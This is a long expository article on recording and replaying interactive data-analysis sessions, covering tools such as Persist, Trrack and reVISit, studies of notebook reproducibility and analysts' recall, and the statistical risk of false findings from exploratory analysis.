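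Like the tagging prototype described earlier, Gadhave and colleagues' prototype stores a cluster as an algorithm with its settings and details such as the cluster's centre. On new data, it reruns the algorithm and looks for the best match. In one of their test datasets, the analyst had filtered out a cluster that split into two in the next version. She might now want to remove both halves, only the upper one, only the lower one or neither. The prototype treated the two halves as one large cluster, which was the closest match to the old selection but not necessarily what she wanted. No algorithm could determine from the data which she wanted, because that depends on why she removed the cluster.

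### Turning a session into a workflow

The prototype has an analyst review such cases. It displays the old and new data together, marks added and removed points, and draws trails behind points that have moved. Each step in the history shows a question mark until the analyst approves it for the new data. She can also reject a step and replace it, as she would for the split cluster.

She explores freely, without having to plan a workflow in advance as she would in VisTrails. When she reaches a result worth keeping, she takes the branch that led to it, deletes the unnecessary steps and saves the rest under a name. The saved workflow can filter, label, categorize or group items, and a companion Python library can then run it like a function on a new table. This is convenient for reuse, but the trimmed workflow would leave out the hospital analyst's latest-year view.

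Gadhave and colleagues demonstrate the method with COVID-19 figures for different countries. They plotted new cases against new deaths for January 2021, selected the outliers as a pattern, and drew boxes to sort them into categories such as "High Deaths–Low Cases". They then loaded the data for June, when cases and deaths had fallen in most countries. The pattern matched the new outliers, but several fell outside all the January boxes and received no category.

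The two kinds of rule no longer matched because "outlier" is relative to the other countries. In June it covered countries with only moderate outbreaks, while the boxes still used January's cutoff for a high number. Neither rule is wrong, and the missing categories at least gave the analyst a hint of the mismatch. If she had defined the categories as patterns too, the rerun might have labelled moderate outbreaks "high" without any sign that the meaning had changed.

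The method's designers acknowledge that it handles added rows, removed rows and changed values, but not added or removed columns, and that on an unrelated dataset it would almost always give incorrect results. Evidence that people would benefit is also limited. Four practitioners, in nursing, public health, surgery and chemical engineering, watched a demonstration and gave feedback, but none tested a workflow on their own data. They liked the branching history and the idea of reusable workflows, but two with a strong background in statistics were reluctant to rely on suggested patterns without details of the algorithms. Reuse seems under-studied more generally. *On the Reusability of Data Cleaning Workflows* (2022) reports that researchers had given the topic little or no attention.

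### Persist and interactions that survive a rerun

Many analysts work in computational notebooks, the best known being Jupyter, which combine text, blocks of code called cells, and the output of each cell. Notebooks can include interactive charts, but analysts usually can't reuse what they do in them. *Live, Rich, and Composable* (2023) explains that in Observable, a notebook for web programming, what a user does in an interactive widget generally disappears when the notebook reloads. Slides for a talk from TU Graz (2026) still call visualizations in notebooks a "dead end", because later code can't use a label or filter applied on the chart.

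*Persist* (Gadhave, Cutler and Lex, 2024) is a Jupyter extension that addresses this. The analyst adds one line of code to a chart, and Persist puts a toolbar and a history graph from Trrack beside it. Persist translates each interaction into an operation on the dataframe, the table that the notebook's code works with. If she selects 28 dots, the dataframe gains a column that shows whether each hospital is selected. If she filters out the small hospitals, their rows disappear, and if she assigns categories, a new column holds them. The next cell can use the altered table like any other.

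Persist saves the history inside the notebook file, so a colleague who receives the notebook also receives the interactions. When somebody runs the cell again, Persist starts from the original table and reapplies the steps in order, even if the data or the chart's code has changed. If a step no longer makes sense, for example because a column is missing, Persist raises an error. It raises no error when a selection box still works but now encloses the wrong hospitals, so the analyst would have to notice that herself.

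To test Persist, Gadhave and colleagues recruited 11 students who had used Python and Pandas, the standard Python library for dataframes. Each student did seven tasks twice, once with Persist and once by writing Pandas code, using data on Utah avalanches in one round and video game sales in the other. The tasks included renaming columns, removing outliers and creating categories. In the coding round, the students could look things up or ask ChatGPT.

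On the six tasks that involved changing the data, students were at least three times faster with Persist on average. They completed 75 of 77 tasks correctly with Persist and 66 of 77 with Pandas, skipping eight of the Pandas tasks. When the researchers reran all the notebooks, the 11 Persist notebooks ran without errors, but four of the 11 Pandas notebooks produced errors. Another Pandas notebook gave the wrong table unless someone ran a particular cell twice.

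The difference in reruns is encouraging but small, and most of the failures were in notebooks with skipped tasks. Gadhave and colleagues say that a firm conclusion would need a more powerful study. The tasks also suited Persist, which supports all the operations they required. Coding assistants have improved much since the study, so the gap in speed is probably narrower now. More importantly for reuse, the rerun test used the same data, so it shows that Persist can repeat a session but not how often a repeated session would still be right after the table changed.

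Some students were wary of selecting points with a mouse when the instructions gave exact numbers. Mouse selections can also make a history harder to check. Someone who means "at least 100 beds" but drags a box may record a lower edge of 98.7, and a reader can't tell whether that number was deliberate.

### Writing the interactions out as code

Other systems turn interactions into ordinary code. Wrangler, from 2011, lets people clean a table by direct manipulation and exports the steps as a script. Wrex, a Jupyter extension, generates code from examples the user supplies in a grid. B2 adds a code snippet to the notebook when the user selects something on a chart, and Mage does the same by filling in templates. *A Graphical Workflow Exploration Environment For Visual Analytics* (2022) mentions an earlier system that turned whole interaction logs into a script for use on other datasets.

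Gadhave and colleagues chose not to generate code because the snippets clutter the notebook, sit apart from the chart that produced them, and may no longer match it if somebody edits them. A linear list of snippets also represents branches badly.

Generated code has advantages for someone checking the work, though. A line that keeps hospitals with at least 100 beds can be read without the charting tool and run years later if Python and Pandas still support it, whereas a Persist history needs Persist. The clutter can also help a reviewer, because B2 timestamps each snippet and comments out older ones instead of deleting them, which keeps abandoned selections visible in the notebook. The Persist paper mentions a comparison with B2 as future work.

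### How often code reruns

Code may be easier to read than a history file, but it often fails to run on another person's machine. In the best-known study, Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million Jupyter notebooks from GitHub. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) reports their finding that 24% of the notebooks ran and 4% produced the same output.

Many of those notebooks were probably personal experiments that nobody expected to reuse. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, therefore tested 42,546 notebooks from more popular GitHub projects. Popularity didn't help much. When run unmodified, 34,659 of the notebooks (about 81%) failed, compared with 47% to 83% in earlier studies.

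Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*. They examined 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. They ran each project in a container, an isolated package of software, and automatically installed whatever the code seemed to need. Only 59 notebooks ran without errors, and only 15, or 3.4%, matched the original output in every cell. In 238 notebooks, at most about a fifth of the cells matched.

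Samuel and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to code that gives different results each time, such as code that uses random numbers or the current date. They found such code in 114 notebooks. But crashes must account for more of the mismatch than they suggest. Only 59 notebooks ran without errors, so at least 179 of the 238 poor matches contained an error. The paper also reports a 71.5% success rate for projects without a list of required software, which is hard to reconcile with 59 successes out of 443.

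These results are a harsh measure of whether the research could be reproduced. The sample was not fully random, the container used a fairly recent Python version that can't run some older notebooks, and nobody tried to fix errors. A single changed output also prevents a perfect match, even if it doesn't affect the finding. Even so, at least 44 of the 59 notebooks that ran cleanly produced some output that differed from the author's.

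Missing packages and data files cause many of the failures. Nguyen and colleagues judged 21.3% of notebooks beyond repair, though their paper is unclear whether this is a share of all the notebooks or only of those that failed. They also used a language model to supply what was missing. In one case, the model invented a data file for a lesson on classification, and all 24 cells then ran. This helps someone learning the method, but a result computed from invented data can't confirm anything about the original.

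Other notebooks are missing their history. One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples shows valid output from a function that no longer appears in the notebook. The author had evidently defined it earlier, and it stayed in memory after the code was gone. The order in which the author ran the cells can also get lost. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a follow-up to the study of 1.4 million notebooks raised the share it could reproduce from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different orders. So in about one notebook in ten, the code was adequate and only the right order was missing.

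Persist records the sequence of interactions on its charts, which partly solves this problem. But its history is stored in a notebook, so a missing data file in the first cell would still stop everything after it from running.

### What a matching record proves

When a rerun works, a reader still has to decide whether the result is the same. The reader can compare the two records, but Koop's examples give reasons to be cautious about treating a match as proof.

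In Koop's example of a chart redrawn with different default settings, the records match although the pictures differ, so a matching record doesn't prove that two people saw the same thing. He warns against assuming that such differences are only cosmetic, since colours and symbols affect what people perceive. If the hospital chart's horizontal axis started at 8 patients per nurse by default, most ordinary hospitals would be off the screen and the clump would no longer stand apart.

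In the case of the missing data point, the record is better evidence than the picture, provided that the record identifies the exact data and not just a file name. Koop adds that if the missing dot was hidden behind another one, even comparing every pixel would find no difference. But the record can show only that the data changed, not whether the change matters. Losing one hospital out of 340 would hardly affect a count of 23 out of 28 unless that hospital was one of the 28.

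Different steps can also produce an identical picture, for instance when a programmer calls a plotting command by another name. The records then differ even though the chart was reproduced, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the reproduction failed.

A reader who wants to confirm the hospital chart should compare the data, then the settings that affect the picture, then the picture itself. The recorded steps are most useful when a comparison fails, because they help locate where the two analyses diverged. They can't show whether both people drew the right conclusion.

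### Replaying the sessions of study participants

Researchers who run experiments on charts also use replay to try to find out why a participant gave a certain answer, which is often unclear from a log of clicks. Nobre, Wootton and colleagues proposed in *reVISit* to record each participant's interactions as provenance so that researchers could examine them after the study. Cutler, Wilburn and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *ReVISit 2* that covers an online study from design to publication and can replay a participant's session.

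Suppose a participant is asked how many hospitals in the clump are private and answers 19 instead of 23. The log contains one selection, four hovers and an answer after 40 seconds. In the replay, a researcher might see that a label covered four of the dots each time the participant moved the pointer towards them. The log includes all the events, but the overlap is visible only on the reconstructed screen. Researchers who watch replays during a pilot still have time to fix the label.

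Few tools can replay a recorded history. *ReVISit 2* compares 18 tools for running studies. Six of them log interactions, and only reVISit 2 itself replays them. Its developers made the comparison, but it fits an earlier observation by Cutler and colleagues that existing logging tools did not capture a complete, replayable history.

A log is better than replay for questions about many people, such as how often participants used a filter, because watching hundreds of sessions would be tedious. A researcher can use the log to find unusual sessions and replay only those. Cutler and colleagues point out that Trrack's labels and times save researchers from coding each session by hand.

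Replay also depends on what the software tracked. ReVISit 2 automatically records interactions with charts made in Vega, a common charting language, but researchers have to add tracking to other interactive displays themselves. It has no eye tracking, so a participant who studies the chart for a minute looks the same as one who has left the room. It can record and transcribe speech, which may help tell them apart if the participant talks while working. Its developers tested it by replicating three earlier studies and interviewing three users. These tests show that it can run real experiments, but they don't measure how many more problems researchers find with replay than with a log.

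## What people recover from a recorded history

Researchers have tested in experiments how much people recover from a recorded history, both when they read another analyst's and when they review their own. Participants could usually work out what the analyst had done, but had more trouble working out why. Hardly anyone has tested whether a history helps a reader notice that a conclusion is wrong.

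### Outsiders reading an analyst's log

*Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions* (Dou, Jeong and colleagues, 2009) studied 10 financial analysts as they searched 300 invented bank transfers for signs of fraud. Eight of them had training in fraud detection. Each spent 20 minutes thinking aloud while using WireVis, a program that charts transfers by account, date and keyword. When analysts narrowed the search to a single transfer, they wrote it down and noted whether it looked suspicious. WireVis logged each action that changed the display.

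Four students then tried to reconstruct each session from its log. They knew WireVis but had no training in fraud detection. They had a timeline of the analyst's actions and a map of the transfers the analyst had looked at, but did not see or hear the recordings. On average they spent 13 minutes studying a log and 11 minutes writing down what they thought had happened.

Dou and colleagues compared these accounts with transcripts of the recordings. They scored findings, meaning decisions about a transfer; strategies, such as looking for accounts that combined the keywords "Mexico" and "Pharmaceutical"; and methods, the steps that carried out a strategy. The students recovered 79% of the findings, 60% of the strategies and 60% of the methods. They also reported some things that never happened, and counting these against them lowered the scores slightly, to 76%, 55% and 58%.

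Findings were easier to recover partly because students got credit for noticing that the analyst had made a decision, without having to say whether the analyst judged the transfer suspicious. The analysts also stopped clicking while they wrote on the sheet, which left gaps in the timeline. The students soon learned to look for these gaps first and work backwards.

Grading was much stricter for strategies. If an analyst was looking for five keywords and the student named four, the answer counted as wrong. Giving half a point for partly correct answers raises the scores to 71% for strategies and 73% for methods, but only to 82% for findings, so strict grading accounts for roughly half of the gap.

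The students did worst at recovering the methods of two analysts who had looked for spikes in a chart of transfers over time. The log listed what these analysts clicked on, but the students could not see the spikes that prompted the clicks. Dou and colleagues suggest linking the log to a video of the screen. A history that can redraw each state would serve the same purpose.

Students scored higher on the later logs, which Dou and colleagues attribute to practice. However, all four students read the logs in the same order, so the last few analysts may just have been easier to follow.

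### Analysts recalling their own work

For *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process* (2010), Lipford, Stukes and colleagues interviewed 10 analysts about their own steps immediately after the same 20-minute task. These were probably the same people as in the study by Dou and colleagues, because their experience and training match so closely. During the interview, participants could consult only their list of transfers, not the display.

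The analysts remembered their plans well, describing 23 strategies correctly and guessing wrongly at two. They remembered their methods poorly, and of 27 descriptions, one was fully correct, 21 were partly right and five were wrong. One analyst said that an odd entry on the map and then a spike had led her to a transfer, but she could not remember that the odd entry was an unusual combination of three keywords. Three analysts recorded the same transfer twice during the session after finding it in the same way both times.

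Like people who keep written notes, these analysts tended to leave out lines of inquiry that led nowhere, apparently without meaning to hide anything.

About a year later, Lipford and colleagues repeated the task with 10 participants, two of whom had taken part before. This time, after an interview without aids, participants went through a timeline of their own actions. They mentioned eight strategies they had not brought up before and added 33 details about strategies. They recalled no new methods and added only one detail about a method, but this matters less because the steps were already on the screen.

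The timeline was most useful for bringing out reasons. Participants made 50 comments about why they had done something, without being asked. One said he had searched for transportation and car parts together because he was thinking of a "chop shop", a garage that strips stolen cars. Lipford and colleagues found almost no such comments in the unaided interviews.

The design exaggerates the benefit, though. In the unaided interview, participants were asked only how they had reached their suspicious transfers, but in the second they were asked to describe the whole session from the beginning. That change alone would lead them to mention more false starts. Participants were also describing their session for the second time, and no comparison group had a second interview without the timeline.

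The reasons participants gave are hard to verify. Lipford and colleagues could check about half of them against what participants had said while working, and found none that were wrong. The rest might be accurate, or participants might have looked at their clicks and come up with a sensible explanation. Lipford and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who explain a task afterwards are prone to forgetting and fabrication. Participants also sounded more confident with the timeline in front of them. That confidence would help an analyst defend a sound result, but it could also make a mistaken reconstruction more persuasive.

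In a pilot test, participants had trouble following a video of their own session because few actions changed the screen much, which suggests that more detail isn't always better. *Evaluating How Level of Detail of Visual History Affects Process Memory* (Ragan, Goodall and Tung, 2015) varied the amount of detail in the visual histories shown to people who had analyzed text documents. Even a view of the final workspace, with none of the earlier states, significantly improved their memory of the process.

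If this holds more widely, reopening a state link to her own chart may remind an analyst of much of how she made it. A stranger who opens the same link has no such memories to recall. *Evaluation Methodology for Comparing Memory and Communication of Analytic Processes* (Ragan and Goodall, 2014) treats memory and communication as separate things to measure, and a tool that helps with memory may do little for communication.

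### Taking over somebody else's analysis

A colleague who takes over an unfinished analysis has to understand the earlier work and then add to it. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies* (2022), Block, Esmaeili and colleagues gave 36 students 30 minutes to continue an investigation into whether arms dealers had spread a fictional disease. Only 16 of the 103 documents were relevant to the answer. Most of the students studied computing, and on average they rated their data analysis ability at about 3 out of 10.

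All 36 students received a note from "Analyst A", whose session a researcher had acted out. Analyst A's conclusion was only partly correct. Twelve students had only the note. Another twelve also had a coverage summary, which listed countries and showed how many of the documents about each one Analyst A had opened. The remaining twelve also had a history that divided the session into 11 chronological segments and showed the searches and highlighted phrases in each.

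In interviews afterwards, only 3 of the 12 students with the history gave a confident answer, compared with 17 of the other 24. The difference across the three groups was statistically significant, but comparisons between pairs of groups were not, so it's unclear which groups differed. The measure of confidence was also rough, because it counted students as unsure if they used more than two phrases such as "I guess", or if they said a link was only possible.

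Block and colleagues argue that the history took longer to understand because students had to make sense of Analyst A's process as well as the documents. Several students said they felt overwhelmed. Students with the history did half of their filtering (searches and clicks on the summary) in about the first 12 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for the coverage group and nearly 19 for the group with only the note. However, students had to click in the history to see which documents belonged to a segment, so the early filtering may be due more to the design of that panel than to histories in general.

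Analyst A was partly wrong, so a student who had low confidence after studying the session may have understood it better than one who gave a firm answer.

The history also seems to have kept students closer to Analyst A's path. Compared with the group that had only the note, a significantly smaller share of the documents they opened were new, meaning that Analyst A had not opened them. Part of the difference arises because students with the history opened fewer documents. The median student opened about 28 with the history and about 41 with only the note. Analyst A opened 15, so a student who opens 28 different documents must open at least 13 new ones (46%), and a student who opens 41 must open at least 26 (63%). The shares would therefore probably have differed even if both groups had been equally willing to look beyond Analyst A's documents.

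Students who set out to verify Analyst A's work reopened 80% of the same documents. Those who followed their own keywords reopened only 40%, and Block and colleagues noticed that they generally reached a fuller and more accurate picture. The groups were small and students chose their own approach, so better analysts may have preferred to use their own keywords. Still, the result fits the distinction between reproducing and replicating. A student who rereads the same 15 documents can catch a misreading but won't find evidence in documents that Analyst A never opened.

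These categories came largely from an earlier handoff study by Zhao and colleagues, in which people built diagrams of what they knew, with or without a timeline of the diagram's earlier states. According to Block and colleagues, Zhao's participants used five strategies: tracing the first investigator's work from its origin, jumping around at random, starting over, browsing without a plan, and following the best-connected items in the diagram. The choice of strategy seemed to affect how complete the investigation was. Four of Block's students also started over, and put Analyst A's note aside for at least 15 minutes to avoid its influence or to compare their own reading with it later.

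Coverage summaries make more sense when the data are a table with many columns. Sarvghad and Tory (2015), in *Exploiting Analysis History to Support Collaborative Data Analysis*, point out that a chronological list of past charts makes it hard to see which columns people have examined, and in which combinations. If the hospital table has 12 columns, an analyst could plot 66 pairs. Someone reading a list of her 40 charts would have to cross off pairs one at a time to find out that she never compared staffing with region, but a grid of the pairs would show the gap immediately. Sarvghad and Tory's experiment compared how coverage views and timelines affected analysts' accuracy and how much of the data they explored. Block and colleagues designed their study to extend that work from tables of numbers to text.

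A coverage summary leaves out the order of the steps, which sometimes matters. It could show that the hospital analyst looked at the latest year, but not that she did so only after selecting the clump.

### Seeing one's own history while exploring

Some tools show people their history while they work, which can change what they do next. HindSight, a 2017 technique by Feng and colleagues, marks the parts of a chart that the user has already visited. Block and colleagues describe a version that fades these parts so that the rest stands out, and report that people explored further as a result. If the hospital analyst's tool had done this, she might have noticed that she had hardly looked at the public hospitals.

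*ProvenanceWidgets* (Narechania, Odak and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people who could see traces of their past activity looked at more new data, and others in which they kept returning to the same data. The difference may depend on the design, since making visited dots larger or brighter draws attention back to them. It may also depend on the person. For example, an analyst who already suspects private hospitals can use a display of her coverage to focus on them even more.

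Traces of other people's activity can have a similar effect. In a study of Scented Widgets, which are buttons and sliders that show how often other people have chosen each setting, users made substantially more unique discoveries. But unique discoveries are not necessarily true, and wider exploration gives an analyst more chances to find a coincidental pattern.

ProvenanceWidgets is a library of sliders, menus and other controls that show how they have been used. For example, a slider for the minimum number of beds would have a small bar above each value the analyst had tried. A taller bar means she chose that value more often, and a darker one means she chose it more recently. Four developers had a week to build an application with the library, and all four succeeded and found it useful. The library's designers have not yet studied how well it helps people who explore data.

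Narechania also worked on ProvenanceLens, which has had such a test. The tool, presented in *Utilizing Provenance as an Attribute for Visual Data Analysis* (Narechania, Guo and colleagues, 2025), treats a user's history as two extra columns in the data, frequency and recency. An item's frequency is the number of interactions with it divided by the number for the most-used item. Its recency is the position of its latest interaction in the whole sequence divided by the total number of interactions.

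Suppose the hospital analyst hovers over hospital A's dot six times, B's three times and C's once. Their frequencies are 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. If her last hover over A was the eighth of the 10, her last over B was the tenth, and her only one over C was the first, their recencies are 0.8, 1 and 0.1. She can then colour, sort or filter the hospitals by frequency or recency, as she would by staffing.

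Sixteen students, nearly all in computing, used ProvenanceLens to finish choosing films for a family holiday. In the scenario, their mother had picked five films and left a record of her exploration. The students answered questions about her history, chose five more films and answered similar questions about their own history. They averaged at least 98.75% on every set of questions. They gave two wrong answers, one of them from a student who hovered over four dots stacked on top of each other and took them for one.

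These scores are less impressive than they seem, because most questions were about facts shown directly in the two columns, such as whether the mother had ever looked at *Titanic*. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how well students would have done with an ordinary list of actions. It does show that people can read such a summary accurately after a short tutorial. One student said he could follow the mother's thinking just from the films she chose, which suggests that this particular history added little to what her choices already showed.

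The students' surprise ratings are more informative. On average, they rated their surprise at 1.6 out of 7 when they learned whether they had looked at the film *Pearl Harbor*, and at 4.2 when they learned which age-rating category they had viewed least. They seem to have been less aware of what they had neglected than of what they had seen. An exploration history could help most by showing people what they neglected.

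Ten of the 16 students either didn't use the two columns when choosing their own films or found them less useful for that task. In an earlier pilot, four doctoral students had also ignored the columns until they had to answer questions, so the researchers added the mother's history, partly to encourage people to use the columns. Some students thought the columns would help more in a longer project, which is plausible because most people can remember what they did seven minutes ago without a record.

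### Did anyone catch a wrong conclusion?

These experiments consistently show that people can recover facts about a session from a good record, but the results for recovering reasons are less encouraging. Strangers missed 40% of the strategies in Dou's study under strict grading, and the people who supplied many reasons in Lipford's study were explaining their own actions. Understanding a session is also only part of checking it, since a reader can understand exactly how the hospital analyst reached her conclusion and still fail to notice that the evidence for it is weak.

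| Study | Who used the record | How they succeeded | Did the researchers score error detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | 4 students | By matching the analyst's account | No |
| Lipford and colleagues | 10 analysts | By recalling their own strategies, steps and reasons | No |
| Block and colleagues | 24 students, plus 12 with only a note | By continuing the investigation | Yes, but found no systematic difference |
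| Narechania and colleagues | 16 students | By answering factual questions about a history | No |

Dou and colleagues planted nine suspicious cases in the data, so they could have tested error detection by asking the students which of the analysts' decisions were mistaken. Instead, their scoring gave full marks to a student who accurately described a strategy, even a poor one.

Block's study came closest to testing whether a recorded history helps people find errors in an analysis. One of the researchers scored each student's written conclusion for several qualities, including whether it recognised errors in Analyst A's work. The scores varied widely and showed no systematic difference between the groups. Block and colleagues acknowledge that neither the task nor the scoring was precise enough to capture meaningful differences, so this result doesn't show that histories are useless for finding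 errors.

With 12 people in each group, a study could miss even a large benefit. Suppose 3 of 12 students caught an error with only the note and 6 of 12 caught it with a history. The rate would have doubled, but a difference at least that large would occur about 40% of the time even if the history had no effect.

The tasks were artificial as well. In most of the studies, sessions lasted half an hour or less, participants were new to the tools, and the data were invented or unimportant to them. Real analyses can take weeks. One of Lipford's participants said, "if you brought me back next week, I'd have no idea what I did". Histories may therefore be more valuable in practice than in these experiments. But real histories are also much longer, and Block's students already struggled with 11 segments.

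A better experiment would give readers a mixture of sound and flawed analyses, some with a history and some without, and ask them which conclusions to reject. The sound analyses are needed to check whether a history just makes readers reject more of everything. Suppose readers without a history reject 30% of the flawed conclusions and 10% of the sound ones, while readers with a history reject 60% and 40%. Readers with a history catch twice as many flawed conclusions, but they also reject four times as many sound ones, and the gap between the two rates is still 20 percentage points. This could easily happen in practice, because almost every honest history contains dead ends and changes of mind that look suspicious to a reader who doesn't know which of them matter.

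## Whether conclusions from exploration hold up when repeated

Analysts can replay a session exactly and still get a misleading chart. If 23 of the 28 hospitals in a clump on the chart are private by coincidence, anyone who reruns the steps on the same table will get 23 again. Exploration is especially prone to mistaking coincidences for real patterns, because people who look at many views tend to report the few that look interesting.

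### The arithmetic of looking many times

Statisticians often judge a pattern by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work. If an analyst accepts any result with a p-value of 5% or less, a single comparison of pure noise has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. For 20 independent comparisons of noise, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For 60, it is about 95%. Statisticians call this increase the multiple comparisons problem.

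Suppose half the hospitals on the chart are private. If ownership had nothing to do with the clump, each of its 28 hospitals would be equally likely to be private or not. The chance that at least 19 would be private is about 4.4%, so a clump with 19 private hospitals would pass the 5% threshold. But if the analyst had tried 15 unrelated colourings, each with the same odds, the chance that at least one would look that lopsided is about 49%. The number of attempts matters less when the pattern is stronger, as with the 23 private hospitals she found. A clump with at least 23 would occur by chance only about once in 2,200 times, so the chance of finding a result that extreme in 15 colourings is still less than 1%.

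Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, imagine an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. If her tests detect 80% of the real ones, she finds eight of them, along with four or five false ones. More than a third of the correlations that pass her tests are therefore false.

The comparisons in a session are rarely independent. Cut-offs of 95 and 100 beds leave nearly the same dots, so trying both adds little to the risk of a false finding, and the formula usually overstates that risk when views overlap. Similar reasoning applies to anything people can repeat and report selectively, such as agent runs or the prompts behind published attribution graphs.

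### Why a glance is harder to count than a test

A statistical test requires a specified comparison and gives a definite result, whereas an analyst looking at a scatterplot may notice a clump, a trend, a gap or an outlier, usually without having decided beforehand which of these would count as interesting. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes comparisons within a view from comparisons between views. Counting the charts an analyst opened would miss the comparisons made within each chart.

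Zhao and colleagues argue that a chart is only a description until somebody draws a conclusion from it or lets it influence what they look at next. In their example, a fictional researcher called Eve explores census data. She looks at the sexes of high earners, then at unmarried people with doctorates, and finally runs one formal test on age. By then, the chance of a false finding has risen from 5% to 9.8% if two of her comparisons count as tests, or to 18.5% if four do. Which ones count depends on what Eve was thinking, and a recorded history of her exploration would also include charts from which she concluded nothing.

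### An experiment with known answers

With real data, researchers usually can't tell which of an analyst's findings are false. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by generating data in which they knew the true relationships. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the experiment in detail.

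The participants were 28 students who had taken at least an introductory statistics course. Each received a different table of 300 or 1,000 records about either an online shop's customers or people's sleep. The researchers randomly paired the columns and built a correlation of random strength into each pair. Columns from different pairs were unrelated. The shopping data had 12 columns, so only 6 of the 66 possible pairs had a real relationship.

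After a 15-minute tutorial, participants had up to 15 minutes to explore the data with bar charts and heat maps. The researchers told them the data was a small but representative sample and asked for "any reliable observations" that could help the shop grow or improve people's sleep. Participants typed their observations into the tool while thinking aloud, and the researchers tracked their eye movements. An experimenter then played each participant a recording of their session, pausing at every interaction to ask what they had been comparing.

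The researchers dropped six observations, such as ones that relied on outside knowledge, which left 155. They scored each as true or false against the model that generated the data, or against a much larger sample from that model when they couldn't get the answer directly from the model. On average, 62.5% of a participant's observations were false, hence the paper's headline figure of "over 60%". Across all participants, 92 of the 155 observations (59%) were false.

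Nearly all the errors were claims that a pattern existed. The averages in the thesis imply that 91 of the participants' 119 claims of a pattern were false, compared with one of their 36 claims that there was no pattern. Participants with more background in statistics were no more accurate, though 28 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Zgraggen and colleagues then translated each observation into a statistical test. They ran the test on the data the participant had explored, on a new table of the same size from the same model, and again on the original data while counting comparisons that participants had made but not reported. The recordings showed 620 of these unreported comparisons, about 22 per person and four times the number of reported observations.

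| How the observations were checked | Average share of accepted patterns that were false |
|---|---|
| By the participant's own judgement | 73.8% |
| By tests on the same data | 11.0% |
| By tests on the same data, counting unreported comparisons | 6.2% |
| By tests on fresh data | 4.6% |

The largest improvement came from testing at all, even on the same data. The tests aimed to keep false findings to 5%, and Zgraggen attributes the excess in the second row to comparisons that the tests didn't correct for. Statistical theory supports that explanation, but the experiment had too few participants to confirm it. The 95% interval around the 11.0% runs from roughly 2% to 20%, which includes both of the lower figures.

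The 73.8% figure depends on the proportion of real relationships that the researchers put into the data. People would make fewer false claims if that proportion were higher. Zgraggen cautions that the error rate could vary greatly with the tool, the data and the users. The fresh tables were also as large as the originals and came from exactly the same population, which real analysts can seldom arrange.

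### Forks the analyst never reached

Counting every comparison still may not be enough. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe four ways of arriving at a test:

1. The researcher has only one possible test and runs it.
2. She chooses one of many possible tests before seeing the data.
3. She runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
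4. She runs many tests and reports the best.

Critics often accuse researchers of running many tests and reporting only the best result, and researchers reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken believe them but think that most would have run a different test if the data had been different. This makes the p-value misleading, because it depends on what would have happened with other data.

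Gelman and Loken describe a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. The link differed between richer and poorer men, but among American students this difference was not statistically significant using the opinion scale from Denmark. The researchers removed two items that seemed unreliable in the United States, and the difference became significant. They disclosed this, and their reason may have been sound. But if the full scale had given a significant result, they might have had no reason to remove anything.

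The hospital analyst could be in the same position. Suppose she coloured the dots once, by owner, because the names she saw when hovering over them belonged to private chains. If those names had suggested a region, she might have coloured the dots by region and published that instead. A complete history would correctly show one colouring. It could expose the fourth procedure, but not the choices she would have made with a different table.

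Gelman and Loken say they often look for new patterns by adapting their analysis to what they see in the data, and they do not conclude that researchers should stop doing so. The problem with this is less serious when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. It is worst for small differences in noisy data, such as a pattern that nearly disappears when the analyst switches from a three-year average to a single year.

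### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers can give the same data to many analysts to see how some of the choices one analyst didn't make would have changed the result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams of analysts to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so. Estimates of the odds ratio, which would be 1 if skin tone made no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors.

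In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams processed the scans the same way, and their conclusions varied substantially.

A reader with the complete history of one team's football analysis could have replayed it perfectly without learning that other reasonable analysts would disagree. Unlike the errors in Zgraggen's experiment, this disagreement might persist however many matches the teams studied, because teams that adjust for different factors are estimating slightly different things.

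### Using a history to count comparisons

A history can still help with the comparisons somebody did make. In an invented example from Zgraggen's thesis, a charity worker looks at ten years of donor records and sees that more new donors than usual gave again in 2016, when the thank-you gift was a USB drive. Tested alone, the 2016 result has a p-value of 0.028. When a colleague learns that the worker also looked at the nine other years and corrects for all ten, the p-value rises to about 0.3. The worker had to remember the nine other charts, which a history would have listed.

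The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a result needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it makes real patterns harder to detect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Zgraggen and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first of 20 with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then accepts the last result that meets its threshold and every result before it.

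Both corrections need the total number of comparisons, which ordinary logs don't contain. Zgraggen and colleagues had to reconstruct it from audio, eye tracking and a second viewing of each session. Zgraggen also trained a simple program to guess from a participant's spoken words what type of claim an observation made, such as a difference in averages or a correlation. It was right about 68% of the time, while always guessing that the claim was about averages would have been right about half the time.

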